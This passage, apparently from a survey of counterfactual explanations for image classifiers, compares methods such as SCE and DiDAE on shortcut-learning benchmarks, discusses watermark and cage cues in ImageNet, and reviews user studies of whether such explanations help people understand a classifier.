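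The most relevant test uses an artificial dataset called Square. Each picture shows a square on a plain background and has four properties: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label is supposed to depend on the square, but in the training pictures the background brightness goes along with it. The classifier learnt to use the background, so the correct counterfactual image changes most of the picture and leaves the object alone. These are the results, where "confirmed" is the share of changed labels that also changed in a separately trained copy of the classifier, and Gain is again the benefit of retraining on the counterfactual images:

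| Method | Labels changed | Confirmed | Semantic sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME (a faster DiME) | 24.0% | 36.7% | 87.9% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 93.4% |

Bender and colleagues also ran SCE without step 3, which limits changed pixels. Every label still changed, but semantic sparsity fell to 61.7% and Gain to 68.7%. The edits favoured the background only about a quarter as often as the classifier did, whereas the two rates nearly matched with step 3. Penalising changed pixels therefore helped SCE find a cause that fills most of the picture, which is evidence against the general form of Goldwasser and Hooker's claim.

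The likely reason is that the square and the background occupy different pixels. Resetting the square removes an unnecessary change without affecting the necessary one. This doesn't work when two attributes share the same pixels, as hair colour and apparent sex do in a portrait.

### Changing one attribute at a time

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, on which Bender is also the first author, names this as a weakness of SCE. Its own method, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder), selects attributes instead of pixels. A large pretrained network turns the picture into a list of numbers z, and a dictionary supplies directions in the space of such lists, each meant to stand for one attribute. If v is one of these directions and c is the picture's position along it, the edit is

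z′ = z + (c′ − c) · v

where c′ is the lowest or highest position that occurs in a set of validation pictures. A linear approximation of the classifier determines which of the two to use. A diffusion model then draws a picture from z′, reusing noise patterns stored from the original to preserve pose and layout.

An example shows how this differs from finding the shortest path to another label. Suppose a classifier's score for "blond" is 5, and the label changes when the score reaches zero. The score falls by 2 for each unit by which the hair darkens and by 1 for each unit by which the face becomes more masculine. The shortest path darkens the hair by 2 units and makes the face more masculine by 1, a distance of √5, or about 2.24. Changing only the hair takes 2.5 units, but the edit is easier to understand because it involves a single attribute.

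Changing the hair alone can also fail. If the darkest hair in the validation pictures is only 2 units away, the edit leaves the score at 1 and the label at "blond". DiDAE had this problem on CelebA, where the researchers chose the training portraits so that sex predicted hair colour in 98% of them. The classifier used both attributes, so after an edit to one, the other still favoured the original label. The paper describes the outcome as close to a coin toss.

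The paper reports these averages for SCE and DiDAE. Here the second column combines both conditions, so it is the share of all pictures whose label changed and whose change the second classifier confirmed. Semantic sparsity is the Hoyer score over two attributes:

| Dataset and method | Changed and confirmed | Semantic sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, SCE | 92.1% | 84.0% | 90.6% |
| Square, DiDAE | 81.9% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
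| CelebA (blond hair), SCE | 96.5% | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair), DiDAE | 58.9% | 61.1% | 35.5% |

SCE did better where the two causes occupy separate pixels. Where they overlap, DiDAE's edits were more than twice as sparse as SCE's, but far fewer of them changed the label. DiDAE is also much faster because it needs no step-by-step search, making about 48 counterfactual images per second on Square, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

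The Gain scores for Square differ widely between the two papers. DiME's rose from 9.3% in 2025 to 69.1% in 2026, and FastDiME's rose from −3.3% to 66.3%. Changes in the retraining procedure may explain this, but DiME reached 69.1% with only 8.0% of its counterfactual images passing both tests. The 12-point lead on CelebA also compares four runs of DiDAE with a single run of SCE.

### A stain that covers the whole slide

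The same group tested the methods on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. They built a training set in which all the tumour images came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so a classifier can learn to recognise the tint instead of the tumour. If it does, the correct counterfactual image changes the colour of the whole slide and leaves the cells as they are.

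The 2026 paper checked its results with a pathology network rather than a pathologist. The network was fine-tuned on a balanced set of images, where it classified more than 90% of every group correctly. It estimated how much each edit had changed the probability of a tumour and the intensity of the stain. Gain on balanced test images was 35.0% for DiDAE, varying by about 10 points between runs, and 22.2% for SCE.

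Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, report a higher Gain on this dataset, 47.9%, with a method that does use masks. At each step, the method compares the edited image with the original and restores every part where the difference is below a threshold. A change of tint is kept if it exceeds the threshold everywhere, so this kind of mask doesn't rule out global changes. But for the second counterfactual image, the method blocks every region that the first one altered, so if the first changed the tint of the whole slide, no tissue is left to edit.

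Staining is a laboratory artefact, and Gain is a suitable check for it because Gain rewards finding misleading cues. It would be the wrong check for a disease that shows as a faint haze over both lungs, because the haze is a legitimate reason for the diagnosis and retraining a classifier to ignore it would make the classifier worse. Instead, a doctor would have to judge whether the edited haze looks like the disease, or researchers would have to compare it with scans of the same patient before and after treatment.

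### Who decides what counts as one attribute?

Counting attributes requires a list of them, and the list affects the result. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the DiDAE paper, used a network for Square that was trained to output exactly the four properties from which the pictures were made. The list therefore included every possible cause before the search began, but nobody can draw up such a list for photographs.

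For CelebA, the attributes are the ones annotators labelled. DiDAE's dictionary for portraits and the network that scores the edits are both fitted to these labels. The paper acknowledges that this favours DiDAE on semantic sparsity.

In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, the search changed the gender classifier's output mainly by shortening a person's hair to just below the ears. The attribute scores did not capture this change because CelebA has no label for hair length. The five highest scores were for heavy make-up, lipstick, high cheekbones, dark hair and rosy cheeks. CelebA also has no label for lighting.

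The number of changes in an edit can be arbitrary because it depends on the labels used. CelebA has a label for "young", so making someone look older can count as one change. Goldwasser and Hooker wanted concrete descriptions and removed this label from their list, so the same edit appears as several changes to hair, make-up and the shape of the face. Both descriptions are accurate, and "older" is shorter, but it doesn't show users which signs of age the classifier responds to.

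An algorithm can also find the directions without labels. On Square, the simplest such algorithm separated the brightness of the square from that of the background, but its two directions for position mixed horizontal and vertical movement. The algorithm finds the directions in which the pictures vary most, which may not be the ones a person would name.

For ordinary photographs, the DiDAE paper used a published dictionary of 6,144 directions that another program had named. The researchers ranked the directions by how often an edit along each one changed the real classifier's label and moved the picture in the intended direction. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, one of the top directions was "tracks". The before-and-after pictures showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track rather than for rails in general. The first author decided which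 directions were legitimate and which were misleading.

### When the generator changes two things at once

Even with a good list of attributes, the generator may be unable to change one without changing another. If most of the blond people in its training pictures are women, making someone blond may also make them look more feminine.

Goldwasser and Hooker saw something like this when they edited faces along a single direction for age. One woman's hair became shorter, and a man lost his facial hair and gained a hint of lipstick. But the direction came from the classifier, a simple linear model in the generator's space, so the edit may have shown correctly that the classifier confused age with gender, which would be a useful finding. Mixing two attributes is a fault in the edit only if the generator caused it.

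Zeid and Bender's best-known example has the same ambiguity. In portraits, their method changed eye colour along with hair colour, and they conclude that the classifier used blue eyes as a misleading cue for "blond". That is plausible, since blue eyes and blond hair are correlated. But Stable Diffusion 3 generated the pictures and has probably learnt the same correlation, so it may have changed the eyes even if the classifier ignores them. Changing only the eyes and running the classifier again would show whether the classifier uses eye colour.

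DiDAE's check on its edits doesn't fully solve this either, because it confirms that the intended attribute changed but not that everything else stayed the same. The edits for "tracks" often redrew the entire scene and sometimes left no car in it. When the classifier then predicted "freight car", the view down the track may have been the reason, but the missing passenger car may also have contributed.

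### Watermarks and cages

Some decisions depend on something small that isn't part of the object. Boreiko and colleagues found an example when they used their l1.5 search to change other pictures into "granny smith", a green apple. The counterfactual images repeatedly contained shapes that looked like text. The classifier had correctly labelled one original image as a bell pepper with a probability of 0.95. The counterfactual version contained faint lettering, and the classifier labelled it as a granny smith with a probability of 0.94.

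Almost none of the training pictures of granny smiths show text as part of the scene, so Boreiko and colleagues suspected watermarks. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training pictures for this class, 53 of them from iStockphoto, a seller of stock photographs. Other classes contain watermarked pictures too, but apparently none has such a large share from one seller.

They then tested the idea without any counterfactual images, by adding an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to ordinary test pictures. With the watermark, the bell pepper became a granny smith with a probability of 0.65. The table gives the results for the whole test set before and after. Precision is the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" that really show one, and recall is the share of granny smith pictures that get this label:

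| Network | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% | 57.5% → 50.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% | 76.0% → 62.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (Noisy Student) | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% | 86.6% → 84.1% |

The counterfactual images came only from the robust network, but the watermark lowered the precision of all three networks. In this case, explaining one network revealed a fault that the other two shared. The third network was also trained on a much larger private collection of photographs, which may contain the same watermarks.

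The watermark probably caused only a small number of additional pictures to be wrongly labelled "granny smith". All the precision and recall figures fit a test set with 30 granny smith pictures. If that number is correct, these errors rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet. If the other 999 classes also had 30 pictures each, that would be 10 to 19 additional errors among nearly 30,000 watermarked pictures. Most of the loss in overall accuracy came from other classes, and Boreiko and colleagues note that the watermark's lines resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels.

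The watermark therefore seems to change the decision mainly when the pictured object already has something in common with a green apple, as a pepper does. It appeared often in the counterfactual images because the search looks for anything that raises the target score. This makes the search good at finding misleading cues, but how often a cue appears in the edited images doesn't show how many real decisions depend on it.

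Boreiko and colleagues found a second case in a picture of a coral reef. With "tiger shark" as the target class, the search added a shark coming in from the left. With "white shark", it added only a grid, which didn't appear for tiger sharks or hammerheads. Many training pictures of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. The edited images and an inspection of the training pictures suggest that the classifier associates these cages with white sharks. Adding cages to test pictures, as was done with the watermark, would strengthen the evidence.

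This example is useful because the original picture contained no shark. An attribution map can only highlight what is already in the picture, whereas the search drew the missing cue. But with no shark to outline, a score for overlap with the target object couldn't be computed. If the outline of another object in the reef were used instead, the score would depend on where the grid happened to fall.

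The DiDAE paper reports similar cues around the object. In a test with crocodiles and lizards, some of the highest-ranked edits replaced rocks with grass behind an unchanged lizard. In another, the researchers had selected the training pictures so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat". The jet ranked first, with 92 changed labels that passed the check. The edits added or removed the jet while the boat stayed the same. A perfect edit of this kind would not overlap with the boat.

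When a classifier uses the background, the change should overlap with whatever the classifier uses rather than with the object. Researchers know what that is in advance only if they put it there. Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of portraits so that the tag predicted smiling. DiME changed 88.5% of the labels on this task, but the second classifier confirmed only 12.4% of those changes, and Gain was 3.0%. With SCE, the second classifier confirmed all the changes, and Gain was 69.6%. For an ordinary photograph, where nobody knows the cause beforehand, it is better to follow the watermark test and look for a possible cause in the counterfactual images, add it to other pictures, and count how many labels change.

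## Which changes help people understand a decision?

Studies with people separately measure whether viewers like a counterfactual explanation, whether they can name what changed, and whether they can predict the classifier's labels or find and correct its mistakes. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, if adding glasses to a portrait changes the label from "young" to "old", a viewer may like the explanation and be able to name the change, but still be unable to predict how the classifier will label the next person with glasses.

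Such studies are rare. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanation. Of those papers, 36 included a user test and only about 7% compared one method with another. Some of the evidence on images, such as the ratings that Sobieski and colleagues collected for region-constrained edits, concerns only the first outcome.

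### How people correct a misclassified picture

Delaney's group asked people to make counterfactual images themselves. They took 50 handwritten digits that a network had mislabelled and showed them to 42 computer science students, together with the wrong label and the right one. The students had a pen, an eraser and a reset button, and the task was to change each digit so that the program would label it correctly. Half of them were told to make the smallest changes needed. Four algorithms edited the same digits:

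- Min-Edit is the search by Wachter and colleagues, with an l1 distance.
- CEM-PN also favours small, sparse changes, and uses an autoencoder to keep the result realistic.
- VLK is Van Looveren and Klaise's search with class prototypes.
- Revise searches among the pictures that a generative model can produce.

The students changed the digits much more than the first three algorithms did, by both l1 and l2 distance. Asking for the smallest possible change made the students' edits smaller, but they were still larger than those algorithms' edits. Revise's changes were even larger than the students' by l1 distance and about the same size by l2.

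Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' edits of each digit into one picture before comparing that picture with the algorithms' results. The distance from the original to an average picture can't exceed the average distance to the individual pictures, so averaging can make the students' changes look smaller than they were, but not larger.

The size of the changes alone doesn't explain why the students' digits looked better. When the researchers switched off random parts of the network and classified each picture repeatedly, its average confidence was 0.94 for the students' edits, 0.59 to 0.66 for the three algorithms that made small changes, and 0.33 for Revise. The students' edits were also the most similar to typical examples of the correct class, as measured by the network's gradients. Other measures showed little difference. When tested as a replacement for real training data,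 the students' edits scored 50.1% and VLK's scored 49.3%. On a measure that detects outliers, both VLK and Revise did better than the students. The paper's claim that human edits are much more representative of the correct class therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

A pilot study with five people and 30 quick drawings shows more clearly what a meaningful edit is. People added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had labelled "mushroom". Revise found no solution for this drawing, and the other algorithms made almost invisible changes to a few pixels. In both studies, people added pixels more often than they removed them.

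Delaney and colleagues conclude that people do look for minimal differences, but in meaningful features instead of pixels. However, they did not count how many features changed, so the evidence that people change few meaningful features comes from examples such as the rotor blades.

The task also gave people good reasons to make large edits. They were trying to help a program whose inner workings they didn't know, and a clearly drawn 5 is a safer correction than one that is barely good enough. A pen is also a poor tool for making faint changes to scattered pixels. Delaney and colleagues write that people "prefer" explanations close to a typical example, but participants didn't choose between explanations, name a change or predict a label. The results are evidence against using low pixel distance as a stand-in for what people consider a sensible correction, but they don't show that larger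 changes teach people more about a classifier. The paper also cites a study by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer whose title reports "improved learning" from the closest counterfactuals rather than plausible ones, in an abstract setting.

### Teaching people to recognise birds

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the regions from their region-swap method could teach people to tell two bird species apart. Each session had nine training pictures and five test pictures, with the species labelled "Alpha" and "Bravo". During training, participants could compare each picture with an example of both species. After a wrong answer, one group saw the region that distinguished the bird from the other species, highlighted in both pictures. A second group saw a GradCAM map of the region that mattered most for the predicted species, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong. Participants got no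 examples or feedback during the test.

The participants were 26 graduate students of machine learning, who each completed about six sessions. They classified 78.77% of the test pictures correctly with counterfactual regions, 74.29% with GradCAM and 71.09% without an explanation. The gain over no explanation was about 0.4 more correct answers in a test of five. Goyal and colleagues report that this gain was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the gain over GradCAM only at 51%. Researchers usually require 95%. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the design needed more than 100 participants.

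Nine people who knew nothing about machine learning took part in a smaller study. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual regions. The larger gain is encouraging, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study had no GradCAM group for comparison.

Participants saw explanations only after making mistakes, so those who did well in training saw few explanations. They could also see the rest of the bird and may have learnt from parts outside the highlighted region. Wang and Vasconcelos later darkened everything outside the region to prevent this.

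Vandenhende and colleagues used a similar precaution in a larger study, blurring the rest of the picture. They hired 25 people online and used 155 pairs of species. For each pair, participants studied ten pairs of training pictures and then classified ten test pictures. The explanations showed only the first swap, so region swapping with and without part matching highlighted regions of the same size. These are the shares of correct answers:

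| Method | Random picture pairs | Pairs chosen for better part matching |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Region swapping | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Region swapping with part matching | 80.5% | 82.1% |

For the last column, the researchers chose pictures on which part matching found the same bird part in both photographs more often than the other methods did. This choice exaggerates the method's advantage, but it helps test whether it matters that the parts match. Compared with random pairs, accuracy barely rose with part matching and fell by 12 to 15 percentage points with the other two methods. Most of the gap therefore comes from people learning poorly from mismatched regions, such as a wing beside a head. No group studied the birds without explanations, so the mismatched regions may have confused people or merely failed to help them.

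These studies measure something close to the third outcome, but participants predicted the species of a bird, not the output of a classifier. The difference matters when a classifier relies on the wrong features. If it recognised a species by the branches in the background, a faithful explanation would highlight the branches and teach people nothing about the bird. An explanation that highlighted the bill could raise their test scores even though it would misrepresent how the classifier made its decision.

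### Naming what changed

*Explaining in Style* (2021), by Lang and colleagues, introduces StylEx and tests the second outcome directly. StylEx trains a generative adversarial network, which receives the classifier's output, to produce pictures that the classifier treats like the originals. It then searches the numbers that control the generator for those that most affect the classifier. Changing one of these numbers ideally changes a single attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

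The first part of the user study tested whether people could recognise the same attribute in different pictures. Participants watched four short animations. The two on the left showed one attribute changing, and they had to decide which of the two on the right showed the same attribute. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison was an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, which finds attributes in an ordinary generator by comparing pictures with different labels. The researchers used the six top attributes from each method. In a separate test without people, they also computed how often changing up to ten attributes altered the classifier's label:

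| Classifier | Recognised, Wu | Recognised, StylEx | Label changed, Wu | Label changed, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 14.3% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 14.6% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

In the second part, different participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. All the descriptions shared a word for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of Wu's. This is good evidence that people can name the changes and tell them apart.

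The results for leaves show that people can name a change without understanding the classifier. Participants recognised the attributes from both methods equally well, but Wu's attributes changed the label of only 14.6% of the pictures, compared with 91.2% for StylEx. They couldn't have learnt about this difference from the animations. Lang and colleagues established separately that their attributes affected the classifier, and their user study didn't ask anyone to predict the classifier's answers.

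### Finding out which features a classifier uses

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) criticises naming tasks for this reason. The researchers say that asking people to identify a smile in a series of edited pictures can't measure any insight into the model. In their own study, they asked 240 people which attributes a classifier relied on, a question to which they knew the answer.

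The pictures showed two invented animals made of eight blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The position of one pair of legs distinguished them, but some positions were ambiguous. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so using colour could improve the classifier's accuracy. The shape of the blocks was correlated with the legs' position, except in the ambiguous range. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

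To find out what the trained network had learnt, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and recorded its response. The last column shows how much of the change in the network's output a straight line in that attribute explains, where 1 means all of it:

| Attribute | Labels changed | Explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
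| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Each participant saw one kind of explanation. The simplest was a grid of 50 unedited pictures, arranged in five columns from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. The counterfactual group saw rows of edited pictures in which one animal gradually changed into the other. These came from an invertible network, which can turn its internal description back into a picture exactly, so the edits needed no separate generator. A third group saw concepts, which were sets of pictures with highlighted regions that activated the same part of the network's internal description.

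People did better with the grid of unedited pictures than with the concepts. They identified some attributes more accurately with the counterfactual images than with the grid, but overall did about equally well with both. This is the most direct evidence here on the third outcome, and it suggests that studies should always compare counterfactual images with a well-organised set of ordinary examples. It doesn't show whether localised edits would have done better. The edits changed several attributes together, and a mask would not have separated colour from block shape because they occupy the same pixels.

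In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether they approve of a classifier is therefore a poor substitute for asking them what it does.

### Can computed scores replace these studies?

Tests with people are slow, so researchers often use a formula instead. For example, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* measures "understandability" by Hoyer sparsity. Another common substitute is plausibility, which usually means closeness to real images of the target class.

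Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested whether different ways of computing plausibility agree. They ran five counterfactual methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with nine networks and every possible target class, and compared three scores:

- IM1 divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class. Lower is better.
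- A score called implausibility compares the counterfactual image with a sample of training pictures from the target class. Despite its name, higher is better in this study, because it uses a measure of similarity.
- Moran's I, a statistic from geography, measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. Higher is better.

If xᵢ is the value of pixel i, x̄ the average over all n pixels, and wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbouring pixels and 0 otherwise, then

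I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where W is the sum of all wᵢⱼ. The result is close to 1 for smooth patches, 0 for random noise and −1 for a pattern in which neighbours always differ.

The scores hardly agreed. The rank correlation between IM1 and implausibility was 0.014 for digits and −0.066 for photographs, where perfect agreement would be −1 because the two scores run in opposite directions. The correlation between Moran's I and implausibility was 0.262 for digits and 0.17 for photographs, where perfect agreement would be 1. Even such weak correlations are statistically significant with more than 12,000 images in each comparison, so their significance doesn't show that they are useful.

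Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method had the best average IM1 on digits, but the worst implausibility and Moran's I. They also invented IM1, and both the method and the metric depend on autoencoders, which may partly explain its good IM1 score.

Kareem and colleagues compute Moran's I on the counterfactual image, so the score doesn't measure how localised the change is. Applied to the difference map, the same formula would measure the change's cohesion. In one example, a checkerboard pattern in the corner of a digit lowered the score from 0.723 to 0.451, but a nearly invisible adversarial change leaves the score almost the same as the original's. Kareem and colleagues assume that smoother images are easier to interpret, and they are still planning a study with people. Their results therefore don't yet support any of the three human outcomes, though they do show that one score isn't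 enough to establish plausibility.

### The missing test of localisation

A search found no user studies from 2025 or 2026 that vary localisation while keeping the mask size fixed, so the effect of localisation on understanding has not yet been isolated. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) includes counterfactual images of birds, but it examines how interactive controls affect explanations. Its 24 participants saw mock-ups, which make the presentation easy to control but can't show whether people understood a real classifier.

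The bird study by Vandenhende and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, because two of its methods highlighted one region of the same size in each picture. The methods differed in whether the paired regions showed the same part of the bird. On the selected pictures, this changed people's accuracy by almost 18 points, so a compact region of a given size can be helpful or nearly useless depending on what it contains.

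An experiment on localisation could use invented animals like Peeky and Stretchy, with a classifier that responds only to the total dark area on the body. One group would see edits that add a single 400-pixel spot, and another would see edits that add four separate 100-pixel spots. Both kinds of edit would change the same number of pixels by the same amount and have the same effect on the classifier's output. Participants would then predict the classifier's labels for new animals. If the first group did better, the arrangement of the pixels would be the likely reason. The experiment should also include a classifier that responds to the number of spots, in case people find one rule easier to guess than the other.

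### When a tidy change suggests the wrong cause

No study seems to have directly tested Sobieski and colleagues' warning that a neat region could make people overconfident. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of explanation and from how the methods work.

Delaney and colleagues describe a controlled study in which van der Waa and colleagues tested a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations didn't improve participants' ability to predict the right answer, compared with no explanation, and participants who received them still followed the app's advice when it was wrong. The study used no images, so it didn't test whether changes confined to a compact region help people understand a decision.

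With images, the explanation method can make a decision seem to have a single cause. *CLEAR* takes the pixels with the highest GradCAM values for the target class, keeps only the largest connected component, and widens it slightly. At the end, it restores the original image outside this region. For age, the method starts with the top 12% of pixels, and it changed the classifier's label in 100% of cases. Signs of age may be spread over the whole face, but a viewer will see changes in only one connected region because the method restricts edits to it.

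Even a correct explanation of one picture can lead someone to infer a false rule. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, bending the animal's body changed the label about as often as changing the shape of its blocks (3.6% and 3.9%). Changing block shape shifted the output in a fairly consistent direction, but the effect of bending was random. A counterfactual image that changed only the bend could be valid and easy to describe. Someone who concluded from it that the classifier associates bent bodies with Stretchies would be wrong, and would need to see more pictures to discover the mistake.

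Researchers could test whether the tidy appearance of edits gives people confidence without knowledge of the classifier. Participants would see pairs of equally compact and realistic edits, only one of which changes the classifier's label, and guess which one it is before seeing the answer. If they felt sure of their choices but did no better than chance, the edits' appearance would be giving them false confidence.
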